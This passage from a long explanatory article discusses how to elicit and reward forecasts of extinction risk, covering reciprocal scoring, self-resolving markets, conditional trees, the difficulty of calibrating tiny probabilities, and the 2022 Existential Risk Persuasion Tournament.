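Lehmann compared Metaculus with a simple statistical model, which assumes that an exchange rate is as likely to rise as to fall each day and estimates the size of its movements from past data. On the 13 currency questions, matched by question and date, the model's error was 0.0421 and the skill-weighted Metaculus forecast's was 0.0725. Always forecasting 50% would have given an error of 0.25. The crowd was small, with 61 people in the main series, and nearly all the questions depended on the dollar in the same year. Still, the result shows that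 a crowd can be less accurate than a simple calculation when a good one is available, which is not the case for most extinction risks.

### What an open crowd offers

Open platforms produce estimates cheaply. A prize pool of $2,500 covered a set of 64 questions that included most of Lehmann's, or about $39 a question. A commenter on *Wisdom of the Crowd vs. the Best of the Best* suggested that the realistic alternative to 200 anonymous volunteers is five very good forecasters who charge $200 an hour. If each forecaster spent an hour on a question, the panel would cost $1,000 a question.

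Forecasts on a platform can also be updated as events happen, whereas the tournament's have not changed since October 31, 2022. The platform's arguments are public too, with more than 370 comments on the main extinction question, and anyone can compare that question's estimate with those on related questions. The regular user who warned people not to defer to Metaculus on such questions also gave the best defence of it, arguing that less open sources may have larger errors that nobody can see.

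On an open platform, no organiser can determine the estimate by choosing a few forecasters, but the people who forecast human extinction are self-selected. Some may take part because they are already worried, and others to joke about whether they will be around to collect their points. Many users never explain their forecasts, so the comments can't show which group influences the median more.

Old forecasts are also a problem on questions that stay open for decades. The forecast of somebody who answered in 2017 and never came back still stands unless they withdrew it. Giving recent forecasts more weight helps if enough people keep returning, but they have little reason to return to a question without prizes. This is less of a problem on popular short-term questions. In the comparison with Manifold, the Metaculus forecasts tended to respond to news faster, and some of the Manifold markets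 went stale. But a busy market can react within minutes, while the Metaculus median may take days.

Metaculus has also drawn panels from its own users. For *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a project on the risk of a nuclear detonation during 2022, it recruited 13 experienced forecasters to work in private. The selection criteria included a score in the top 2% of the site's users, and all 13 had built their track records before Russia invaded Ukraine.

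## How panels can be rewarded before the answer is known

The 13 forecasters in Metaculus's Ukraine project waited less than a year to learn whether anyone had detonated a nuclear weapon. Nobody can score a panel's forecast of extinction by 2100 that soon, if at all. Paying a flat fee would mean trusting the panel to put in the effort, because a forecaster would earn the same for two minutes of work as for two weeks. Researchers have therefore looked for something they can score sooner, such as how well each forecaster predicts the answers of other skilled forecasters.

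### Predicting the other team

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting skilled forecasters into two teams that can't communicate. Members research the question, discuss it with their teammates and submit their own forecasts. The organiser pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. Both medians are known once the forecasts are in, so the organiser can score everyone within days.

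Suppose two teams of five forecast the chance that a pandemic will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Each forecaster starts with $100 and loses $1 times the square of the difference, in percentage points, between their forecast and the other team's median. Team A's median is 2% and Team B's is 3%.

| Team A's forecasts | Prize | Team B's forecasts | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $93.75 | 1% | $99 |
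| 1% | $96 | 2% | $100 |
| 2% | $99 | 3% | $99 |
| 3% | $100 | 4% | $96 |
| 8% | $75 | 10% | $36 |

The organiser could publish the median of all ten forecasts, which is 2.5%.

Squared distance shares the Brier score's weakness near zero, so measuring the distance between logarithms may be better for very small probabilities.

### When honest effort pays

Karger, Monrad and colleagues explain the incentives with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can guess zero without doing any work, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or build a serious model and arrive at 500 million. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Everyone answering zero is an equilibrium, because nobody would gain by switching alone, and the same is true of 100 million and 500 million.

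Suppose Anna always does the work, and Bob and Charlie know that at least one person will. If everyone also expects serious research to lead to the same answer, and the prize is worth the effort, the only equilibrium left is 500 million. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, meaning one that people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The assumption that serious research leads to the same answer is doubtful for extinction. Superforecasters and specialists had months to study the question in 2022, and their estimates still differed by a factor of six.

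A more general model gives each forecaster a payoff of

U = −α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e)

where f is their forecast, θ is the truth, f̄ is the average of the other forecasts, and C(e) is the cost of effort e. The weight α reflects how much they care about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. Their best forecast is

f = (α × their estimate of θ + π × their estimate of f̄) / (α + π)

If forecasters have only their own research to go on and expect others to report honestly, the two estimates are the same and they should report what they believe. The prize also gives them more reason to put in effort. If the variance of a forecaster's error is 1/e, where e is effort, and each unit of effort is equally burdensome, quadrupling α + π doubles the effort and halves the variance.

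The result changes if forecasters start from a figure they all know. Suppose that figure is 100 million deaths, Anna's research points to 500 million, and she trusts the two equally, so her honest estimate is 300 million. She expects the others' research to point to 300 million on average. But they will average it with the shared 100 million, so she expects them to report 200 million. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 200 million too. If the others reason the same way, she should go down to 150 million, then 125 million, and so on towards 100 million. If she and the others care equally about the truth and the prize, she ends up at 233 million.

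Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives a simpler example, in which two people win a reward if they label a picture the same way. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx should write only "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. In theory, such a game can extract at most common knowledge. Lehmann thinks that using a group's median gives people more reason to share what they know, because the median may be a good estimate.

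As a remedy, Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose using large teams that share information freely. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an obscure but important article, a team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time, so a forecaster who has read it can assume that the other team has too. A team of five would miss it 59% of the time, so the remedy does little for the small panels that most organisers can afford.

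Forecasters may also expect the other team to be biased and copy the bias, or skip the research and pick an obvious number. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on an answer. Proposed defences include keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and having outside judges reward the best written arguments. Karger and colleagues add in their 2022 report that the method stops working if each team can guess the other's starting views. That is harder to prevent now that anyone can look up the superforecasters' 1% estimate for extinction. Two teams could both settle on 1% without speaking or doing any research.

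### What the experiments tested

Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the incentive in June 2021 on people from the survey site Prolific. Participants answered ten questions about June 30, less than four weeks away, such as the oil price, the temperature in New York and the number of new COVID-19 deaths in India. After excluding people who rushed or failed basic checks, the researchers had 1,284 participants in three randomly assigned groups. In one group, the five people closest to the real outcomes would each win $100. The second group was offered the same prizes for coming closest to a panel of superforecasters, and the third group's prizes were given out by lottery.

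The table gives each group's median error, first for people's best estimates and then for the full range of outcomes they gave. Lower is better, and zero is the average error of the lottery group.

| Group | People | Best estimates | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
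| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

For best estimates, rewarding people for predicting the superforecasters' answers worked about as well as rewarding them for accuracy. For the full range, it produced about two-thirds as much improvement, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Both rewarded groups also spent longer on the survey, with medians of 41 and 44 minutes, compared with 37 for the lottery group.

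This is good evidence that people will work to predict a respected panel. But as Lehmann points out, the experiment didn't use two teams predicting each other. The superforecasters were competing to match real outcomes, which kept the forecasts that everyone else was predicting tied to reality. On extinction, neither team would have outcomes to match. The questions were also short-term, and people could look up recent data for most of them, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for 2100.

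Lehmann describes a later experiment, by Atanasov and others, on events with low probabilities. People scored against a combination of other people's forecasts were more accurate than people offered no incentive, and about as accurate as those scored with the Brier score. This experiment is closer to the problem of existential risk, but after reviewing more than 25 such methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. Many are also so complicated that participants may not understand what they are being paid to do.

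The second study by Karger, Monrad and colleagues did use two teams. In the summer of 2020, about two dozen forecasters with strong records spent two weeks estimating how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt, so the organisers scored each person against the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

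The teams also forecast deaths without any new policy, which is easier to check. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. One miss doesn't discredit the method, and the forecasters had allowed for a toll that high, but it shows that two teams can agree and both be far off. Later research supported the teams' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little, but found only weak support for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy.

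In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven had sometimes reported something else, though the average difference was only about 15%. Some thought the other team was biased or lacked information that they themselves had. Seven said they had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Even carefully chosen forecasters with strong reputations therefore answered strategically to some extent.

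### Why the target has to be a vetted panel

Reciprocal scoring encourages accuracy only if forecasters believe that the people they are predicting will be accurate. On an open platform, they would have little reason to believe this. If Metaculus paid users for predicting its median, someone who agreed with the superforecasters' 9% for a catastrophe by 2100 would still do best to enter the site's 35%. They could simply copy the figure, because the site displays it. Users could also coordinate to move the median and collect the reward for being close to it.

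However, the people making the predictions don't need to be vetted. The Prolific participants had no forecasting records, and they did well because they were trying to match the forecasts of a panel that had such records. An organiser could let anyone join as long as the panel they were trying to match was closed.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a target that is better informed instead of better vetted. People forecast one at a time and see every earlier forecast. After each one, the market closes with some fixed probability, and the last forecast becomes the stand-in for the truth. If someone changes the forecast from q₀ to q and the final forecast is r, they receive

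payment = r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

With payments multiplied by $1,000, someone who raises the forecast from 2% to 4% earns $15 if the final forecast is 5% and loses $6 if it is 2%. The last few people get a flat fee, but nobody knows in advance who they will be, so everyone has a reason to try.

Forecasters earn nothing under this design if they all repeat the same number. But the proof that honesty is an equilibrium assumes that forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the true outcome. Forecasters who have all read the same few reports on extinction don't meet the second condition. If those reports are wrong, the last forecaster will have seen a long series of forecasts that all rest on the same mistake.

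### Predicting what forecasters will say in 2031

A panel can also be rewarded for predicting a later forecast, as one forecaster suggested in the online discussion about the Ragnarök questions. An organiser could ask a panel in 2026 to predict what a panel will say in 2031 about extinction by 2100, and pay the 2026 panel when the new figure comes out. The 2031 panel could then predict the 2036 panel's figure, and so on. Each panel would be paid after five years instead of having to wait until 2100.

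The reasoning is that people shouldn't expect to change their minds in a particular direction. If they did, they should change them now. In symbols,

P₂₀₂₆ = E₂₀₂₆[P₂₀₃₁]

which says that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities that might seem right in 2031. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming discovery that would raise the estimate to 6%, and otherwise it will be 1%. Today's estimate should be 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. The organiser should score squared distance, because that rewards forecasting the average. A prize for the smallest ordinary distance would reward forecasting 1%, the most likely figure, and the risk of the alarming discovery would disappear from the estimate.

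Rewarding each panel for predicting the next panel's figure corrects temporary mistakes. If a recent war has frightened people into giving high numbers, forecasters who expect calm to return by 2031 can gain by giving lower ones. A lasting bias, however, passes from panel to panel. If future panels will always state three times the true risk, a 2026 forecaster who knows the truth still does best by tripling it. Small errors can also build up. If each panel overestimates the next panel's figure by 5%, the 2026 figure will be almost double the 2096 figure, 14 panels later.

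Extinction causes another problem. The rule has to include the worlds where humanity has died out by 2031 and the correct probability is 100%, but nobody gets paid in those worlds. For one link the effect is small. If the true risk is 1% and spread evenly until 2100, survivors in 2031 should say about 0.93%, so a 2026 forecaster who cares only about the score would say that too. But in a full chain the omissions add up to the whole risk. The 2096 panel gets paid only if humanity reaches 2100, so it scores best by saying zero. The 2091 panel then scores best by predicting that zero, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier panel back to 2026. A single link to a panel that answers honestly in 2031 would therefore be safer than a long chain in which every panel cares only about its score.

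### Conditional trees

A conditional tree links a distant catastrophe to events that will resolve much sooner. Forecasters estimate the chance of each event, then the chance of the catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. An illustrative tree in the 2022 report by Karger and colleagues begins with a 50% chance that AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030. If it does, there is a 45% chance of explosive economic growth by 2045. The risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 is 20% with that growth and 8% without it, a weighted average of 13.4%. If AI doesn't become strong at software engineering, growth is much less likely, and the risk averages 1.4%. Since the two software outcomes are equally likely, the estimated risk before either occurs is 7.4%.

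The tree gives forecasters something to be right or wrong about by 2030, and tells readers how much to change their minds. Its value depends on choosing informative events. For an event A and a catastrophe X, the report proposes

evidence ratio = |mean of p(X|A) − mean of p(X|A′)| / (ε + (SD of p(X|A) + SD of p(X|A′)) / 2)

where A′ means that A doesn't happen, SD is the standard deviation across forecasters, and ε is a small number that presumably prevents division by zero. Say three forecasters put the risk at 10%, 13% and 16% if A happens, and at 0.5%, 1.5% and 2.5% if it doesn't. The means are 13% and 1.5%, and the standard deviations are 3 and 1 percentage points. Ignoring ε, the ratio is 11.5 / 2 = 5.75. For an irrelevant event, such as the Red Sox winning the World Series, the means would be the same and the ratio would be zero.

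The ratio does not account for how likely the event is. Forecasters would learn a great deal about extinction risk from a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, but such an attack is so unlikely that asking about it is rarely useful. Karger and colleagues recognise this and advise looking for events that are both informative and reasonably likely. The ratio also rises when forecasters agree. If all three had said exactly 13% and 1.5%, it would have been enormous, even if they had all made the same mistake.

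The Forecasting Research Institute later tried the method on extinction caused by AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds. They turned the responses into 75 questions and asked eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, to rate how informative each question was. They replaced the evidence ratio with a measure of how much uncertainty about extinction the answer to a question should remove on average, which takes into account how likely the event is.

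Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For questions due later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Questions on the platforms were more often about the speed of AI progress and less often about harm, which made up 20% of the topics from the interviews but only 7% of those on the platforms.

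| Question | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking, housing or travel (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | 1.68% |
| Best of the popular platform questions | 0.28% |

Even questions nine times as informative would resolve little of the uncertainty, since the best one would leave about 94% of it in place. The averages also depend heavily on a few people. One person's strong opinion raised the score of the question about voting and banking, and every question had at least one forecaster who learned little or nothing from it.

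The two groups' answers to that question suggest that a warning sign might narrow their disagreement but not end it. The superforecasters started with an average risk estimate of 0.25% and the specialists with 16.8%. If AI systems did start shutting people out in this way, the superforecasters' estimate would rise about 13-fold and the specialists' would nearly double. Multiplying the averages by these factors gives roughly 3.4% and 32%, so the gap would shrink from 67-fold to about tenfold. The groups would still disagree about whether the risk was small.

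A reader of the institute's summary was surprised that specialists thought a warning would raise the risk, because it might frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six specialists had answered each question. In another of their projects, an overlapping group of worried participants considered warnings in which AI killed many people, and thought these would lower the risk. Whether a warning raises or lowers estimates of the risk can therefore depend on the kind of warning, so a tree built around "a major AI incident" could mislead its readers.

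Forecasts of how people will change their minds are uncertain. The institute opened a public series on Metaculus, *Conditional Trees* (2024), with the extinction question, four of the most informative events, and questions that combine them. When the first events resolve in 2030, the researchers hope to check whether forecasters change their estimates as much as they said they would.

### Rewarding agreement or truth

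The main objection to reciprocal scoring is that it pays people to agree. In the worked example, adding five percentage points to all ten forecasts would raise the published estimate from 2.5% to 7.5% without changing anyone's prize. The prizes depend only on the gaps between forecasts, so the organiser can't use them to judge which estimate is closer to the truth. If both teams share a misconception, they will earn prizes for agreeing on it.

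Karger and colleagues accept that teams may agree because they share misconceptions. They call scores based on this agreement "silver-standard" measures, as opposed to the gold standard of comparing forecasts with outcomes, and say people should trust them only if they prove useful, for instance by reducing random variation or predicting things researchers can check. They suggest asking for forecasts under both standards on every long-range question, which they call shadowing. Researchers can then compare the two on questions that resolve after one, two or five years and see how quickly the silver standard loses its value.

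This is a reasonable reply for near-term questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article, reports that scores for predicting other forecasters' answers identify skill almost as well as scores against real outcomes. An organiser could use them to choose a panel without waiting years for results. But a method that works over two years may not work over seventy, and forecasts can be checked only on questions that resolve. A panel could do well on all of those questions and still misjudge the probability of extinction by a factor of six.

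The 2022 report also describes a contest in which teams try to persuade each other and outcomes decide who wins. If an explanation moves a reader from 20% to 30% and the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.64 to 0.49 and the explanation gains 0.15 points. If the event doesn't happen, it loses 0.05. Persuasive but misleading arguments should therefore lose points over many questions. The scoring gives teams a reason to test their shared assumptions, though again only on events that resolve.

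Karger and colleagues imagine that ordinary expert advice could reduce a 10% extinction risk to 8%, and that better forecasts, questions, explanations and policy rankings could reduce it to 5.7%. They call these figures guesswork. They also advise caution about very long-range forecasts, whether or not the forecasters are predicting one another, and suggest treating survival as a series of five- to ten-year problems.

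## Why calibration is hard to show for very small probabilities

Dividing a long-range survival forecast into five-year periods makes each probability smaller. A 1% risk of extinction by 2100, spread evenly, is less than 0.1% over any five years. Before trusting such a figure, a reader would want evidence that events the forecaster puts at 0.1% happen about once in a thousand times, not once in a hundred. The superforecasters' good calibration on everyday questions doesn't show this, because a large proportional error in a tiny probability hardly changes a forecaster's score.

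### What a tenfold error costs

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and a forecaster says 0.1%. On average, the mistake adds this much to their Brier score:

2 × (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00016

Overstating a very small probability by 0.9 percentage points worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by about 0.00016, on a scale from 0 (best) to 2. Saying that a fair coin has a 50.9% chance of landing heads carries the same penalty. In the 2011–2015 tournament, superforecaster crowds beat ordinary crowds by about 0.045, roughly 280 times as much.

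The logarithmic score is more sensitive. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected penalty is

p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

which comes to 0.014 here, the same as for giving the coin a 58% chance of heads. Underestimates cost more than overestimates. Someone who says one in a million when the truth is 1% loses 0.082 on average, while someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million loses only 0.010.

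A real track record may be too short for average scores to reward the more accurate forecaster. Whenever the disaster doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 0.1% scores better than one who correctly said 1%. A tournament with ten independent questions like this has a 90% chance that none of the events happens and the less accurate forecaster finishes ahead on them. With 100 questions, the chance is still 37%. An organiser who picks a panel from the leaderboard therefore learns almost nothing about who is good with tiny probabilities. Forecasters who habitually cut 1% to 0.1% will usually see their scores improve, so they may even learn from practice to give estimates that are too low.

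Karger and colleagues suggest letting participants practise judgments below 1% in simulated worlds before a tournament. A simulation can run thousands of times, so participants could find out how often events they gave a 0.1% chance happen. But the researchers acknowledge that a century of research has shown how hard it is to transfer skills from one kind of problem to another.

They also recommend conditional trees, in which forecasters reach a tiny probability by multiplying several larger ones, but this method can also go wrong. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after assuming a 50% chance of surviving each stage. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, thinks Silver probably overlooked the links between the stages, since a candidate who survives one may be strong enough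 to survive the next.

### Three hundred questions without a disaster

Imagine that a panel gives each of many possible disasters a 0.1% chance, and a critic thinks the right figure is 1%. If the critic is right and the disasters are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each question. For 300 questions, that is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

The panel would therefore need about 300 questions without a single disaster to reject the critic's figure at the usual 5% level. Rejecting a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000, and rejecting one in a million would take about 3 million. Even if the panel is right, there is a 26% chance that at least one of the 300 disasters happens, and then the panel would need more questions. A clean record also wouldn't show that 0.1% was correct, since 0.01% would fit at least as well.

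History doesn't contain 300 suitable cases. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, the world would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The record is even less informative about extinction, because people can check it only if humanity has survived.

An organiser could write 300 questions about nuclear weapons by varying the country and the deadline, but the answers would depend on the same few crises. If the questions fell into 30 groups of ten, and all ten in a group always had the same answer, they would provide only as much evidence as 30 independent questions. Even if each disaster had a 1% chance, there would be a 74% chance that none happened.

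Forecasters have some long-range records on uncommon events. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation but not changes to national borders. This is useful evidence about slow-moving risks, but countries acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders far more often than a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity.

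Even data on thousands of smaller disasters may not help much in estimating the chance of extinction. titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths followed a power law. Extending the trend to all of humanity gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction from terrorism over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers seven more. The exponent also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference would change the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

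A single surprise is also hard to interpret. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of 30 independent events has about an even chance of seeing at least one happen.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a track record would need far more than 300 questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. One always reports the true probability, and the other does too but never reports less than 1%. For a 95% chance that the first has the better average score, each would need to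 answer about 100 million questions under logarithmic scoring, or a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks.

Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and one may get easier ones. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule. About 99% of those wouldn't help tell the forecasters apart, because they disagree only when the true probability is below 1%. If every question had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A gross overestimate takes even fewer questions to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent one-in-a-million events will almost certainly see none of them happen, which is enough to reject the 1% estimate. The habit is therefore detectable in principle, but there aren't enough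 independent questions about existential risks to detect it there.

### How people state tiny probabilities

Karger and colleagues note that people tend to give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and to ignore them otherwise. A survey about extinction draws attention to them by design. Mathematical training may not help much, since experimenters have found that even professors of mathematics and statistics overestimate small probabilities.

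Rounding also distorts estimates more near zero. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has to turn 0.3% into either 0% or 1%. Rounding down risks an infinite logarithmic penalty, and rounding up more than triples the estimate. Trying not to sound overconfident can also inflate small probabilities. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and, out of modesty, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so the friend's answer is about 700 times too high.

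The Forecasting Research Institute ran two surveys of the public alongside its 2022 tournament. In the first, it asked 912 college graduates for their probabilities of various disasters. In the second, it gave respondents from that sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The table compares the median answers for 2100 with those from the tournament.

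| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists | Public, first survey | Public, "1 in X" with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The public's estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the first survey made him wonder what his team had learned by asking superforecasters and specialists, because the public's answers were between those of the two groups. If people can say 2% and then 1 in 30 million about the same risk, their 2% may mean little more than "unlikely".

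The lower answers aren't necessarily better. When the researchers removed the least likely examples and asked again, several people chose the lowest number offered. They may have been badly calibrated, or they may only have wanted to say that the risk was very low. The public's figure of 1 in 15 million also looks too small. An asteroid helped kill off most of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago, and one such impact every 66 million years would mean about a 1 in 900,000 chance of another by 2100. Humans might survive that impact, but the public's figure also has to cover war, disease and AI.

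The second survey changed both the format and the examples, so its results can't show which change affected the answers. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about this. One thought that odds alone would lower the answers, because people mostly see odds in lotteries and percentages in election forecasts. Another blamed the examples and proposed testing the two changes separately, with one group seeing percentages next to very unlikely events and the other seeing odds next to familiar events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five.

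For anyone hiring a panel, it matters more whether superforecasters would be as easy to sway. The institute hadn't tried the second format on them or on the specialists when Karger gave the interview in September 2024. An institute employee expected a smaller effect, since many specialists already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If the superforecasters' estimate for AI fell only a thousandfold, it would go from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000.

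When it launched, the Forecasting Research Institute listed low-probability events among the critical gaps in forecasting science. Karger described an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares ways of asking about low and middling probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways produce more accurate answers. Researchers can check such answers without waiting decades because they already know roughly how many people die from lightning or falling fridges. These tests could show which questions confuse people, but someone who estimates lightning deaths well may still estimate the chance of extinction badly.

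Karger and colleagues also suggest asking forecasters how large a death toll would have to be before they considered it less than 1% or 0.1% likely. Forecasters then don't have to choose a tiny probability.

Markets have a related weakness, the long-shot bias. Racetrack bettors tend to overpay for horses with little chance, so the odds make those horses look more likely to win than they are. Superforecasters may have a similar bias, because both they and Polymarket seemed to set low probabilities too high on the 25 central-bank decisions. Polymarket's prices might have stayed too high because traders had little to gain from correcting them, whereas the superforecasters may have been rounding or being cautious.

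### Whether these numbers should guide policy

Extinction estimates reached a much larger audience in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026, saying the new estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones.

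An estimate of AI extinction risk is hard to justify to the people a policy based on it would burden, such as a company that has to keep its AI model private. An insurer can point to past accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how often larger ones occur and how much damage they would do. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

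That leaves personal judgment backed by a track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at calling elections is no more reason to trust a forecaster on extinction than on a prediction that aliens will land within a year. The range of answers in the 2022 tournament seems to support them. A quarter of the AI specialists put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower.

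They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI may be more likely to forecast it, and because logarithmic scoring gives an unsure forecaster a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. The first reason is plausible, though the tournament's superforecasters gave fairly low estimates. The second is weaker, because the higher number can be the correct one. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 2% are equally likely to be the right figure gets the best expected score by saying about 1%, which is 100 times the lower figure but is also the correct probability given what they know.

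Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the original essay, is that it's unclear how much safety work a forecast of AI risk assumes, so a government can't easily tell how much more its own policy would add. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids before counting any attempt at deflection, because asteroids would approach anyway. But AI doesn't exist without human effort, and companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that.

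People can also misread a probability. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of disaster at about 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers turn back into vague fears. They want governments to choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. In the 2026 preface, they add that they don't oppose forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a panel of AI experts, and both recommend forecasting nearer events, such as AI's effect on jobs.

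Karger replies that policymakers already rely on probabilities, whether or not they state them. A hearing on AI risk makes sense only if the people there think the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely say how large. A published estimate gives them something specific to dispute. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, adds that stated probabilities let people see who has been right about AI progress. Hickman works for Metaculus, which has an interest in people finding such probabilities useful.

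Suppose a $10 billion programme would halve the risk of extinction by 2100, and a government values each life at $10 million. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the programme is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 4 million. A government that rejects it as poor value is acting as if the risk were lower, even if no official has estimated it.

Someone who refuses to publish an estimate still has to judge the risk, but that doesn't make anyone's estimate accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government can't use a good record on everyday questions to determine whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%, but their objection applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Another reader asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk and still say that restricting AI would probably increase it. The reader also thought that policies should be helpful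 even if the risk turns out to be high.

In a *Financial Times* column, Harford (2026) doubts that exchanging estimates is a good way to start a conversation about regulation. He recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never seriously considered that the power might end up in laptops and games consoles. Similarly, even a correct probability of extinction wouldn't show a government how the disaster might happen or what could prevent it.

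Karger advises trying the estimates of both superforecasters and specialists to see whether the decision changes. The $10 billion programme is easily worth its cost at either 1% or 6%, so a government wouldn't have to settle which estimate is right before paying for it. But at the public's estimate of 1 in 15 million, the programme would be worth only about $2.7 billion. All three results assume that the programme would halve the risk, which is at least as hard to check as the risk itself.

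## The 2022 tournament on existential risk and its first accuracy check

The estimates of 1% and 6% for extinction by 2100 come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger recalls in the interview by Rodriguez and Harris that when he and Tetlock started planning the tournament, they could find only scattered forecasts of such risks, including Ord's personal estimates and a survey filled in quickly at a conference. The XPT put the same carefully defined questions to superforecasters and specialists and gave them four months to debate them.

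The 2022 tournament shows how far two panels can differ on the same question. The questions that have since resolved give a first indication of whether accuracy is a reason to prefer one panel's answer. The tournament included no prediction market or open platform, so it can't show by itself whether a panel does better than either.

### Who took part and what they were paid for

The tournament had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (One of the institute's later posts swaps these numbers, but the published drop-out rates fit only this split.) The experts included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, plus 15 who studied long-run risks in general. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

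Every participant forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions. Participants first forecast alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts on separate teams, where they could discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. Next, they merged the teams so that each group of superforecasters debated a group of experts. Finally, each merged team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing millions of words in total.

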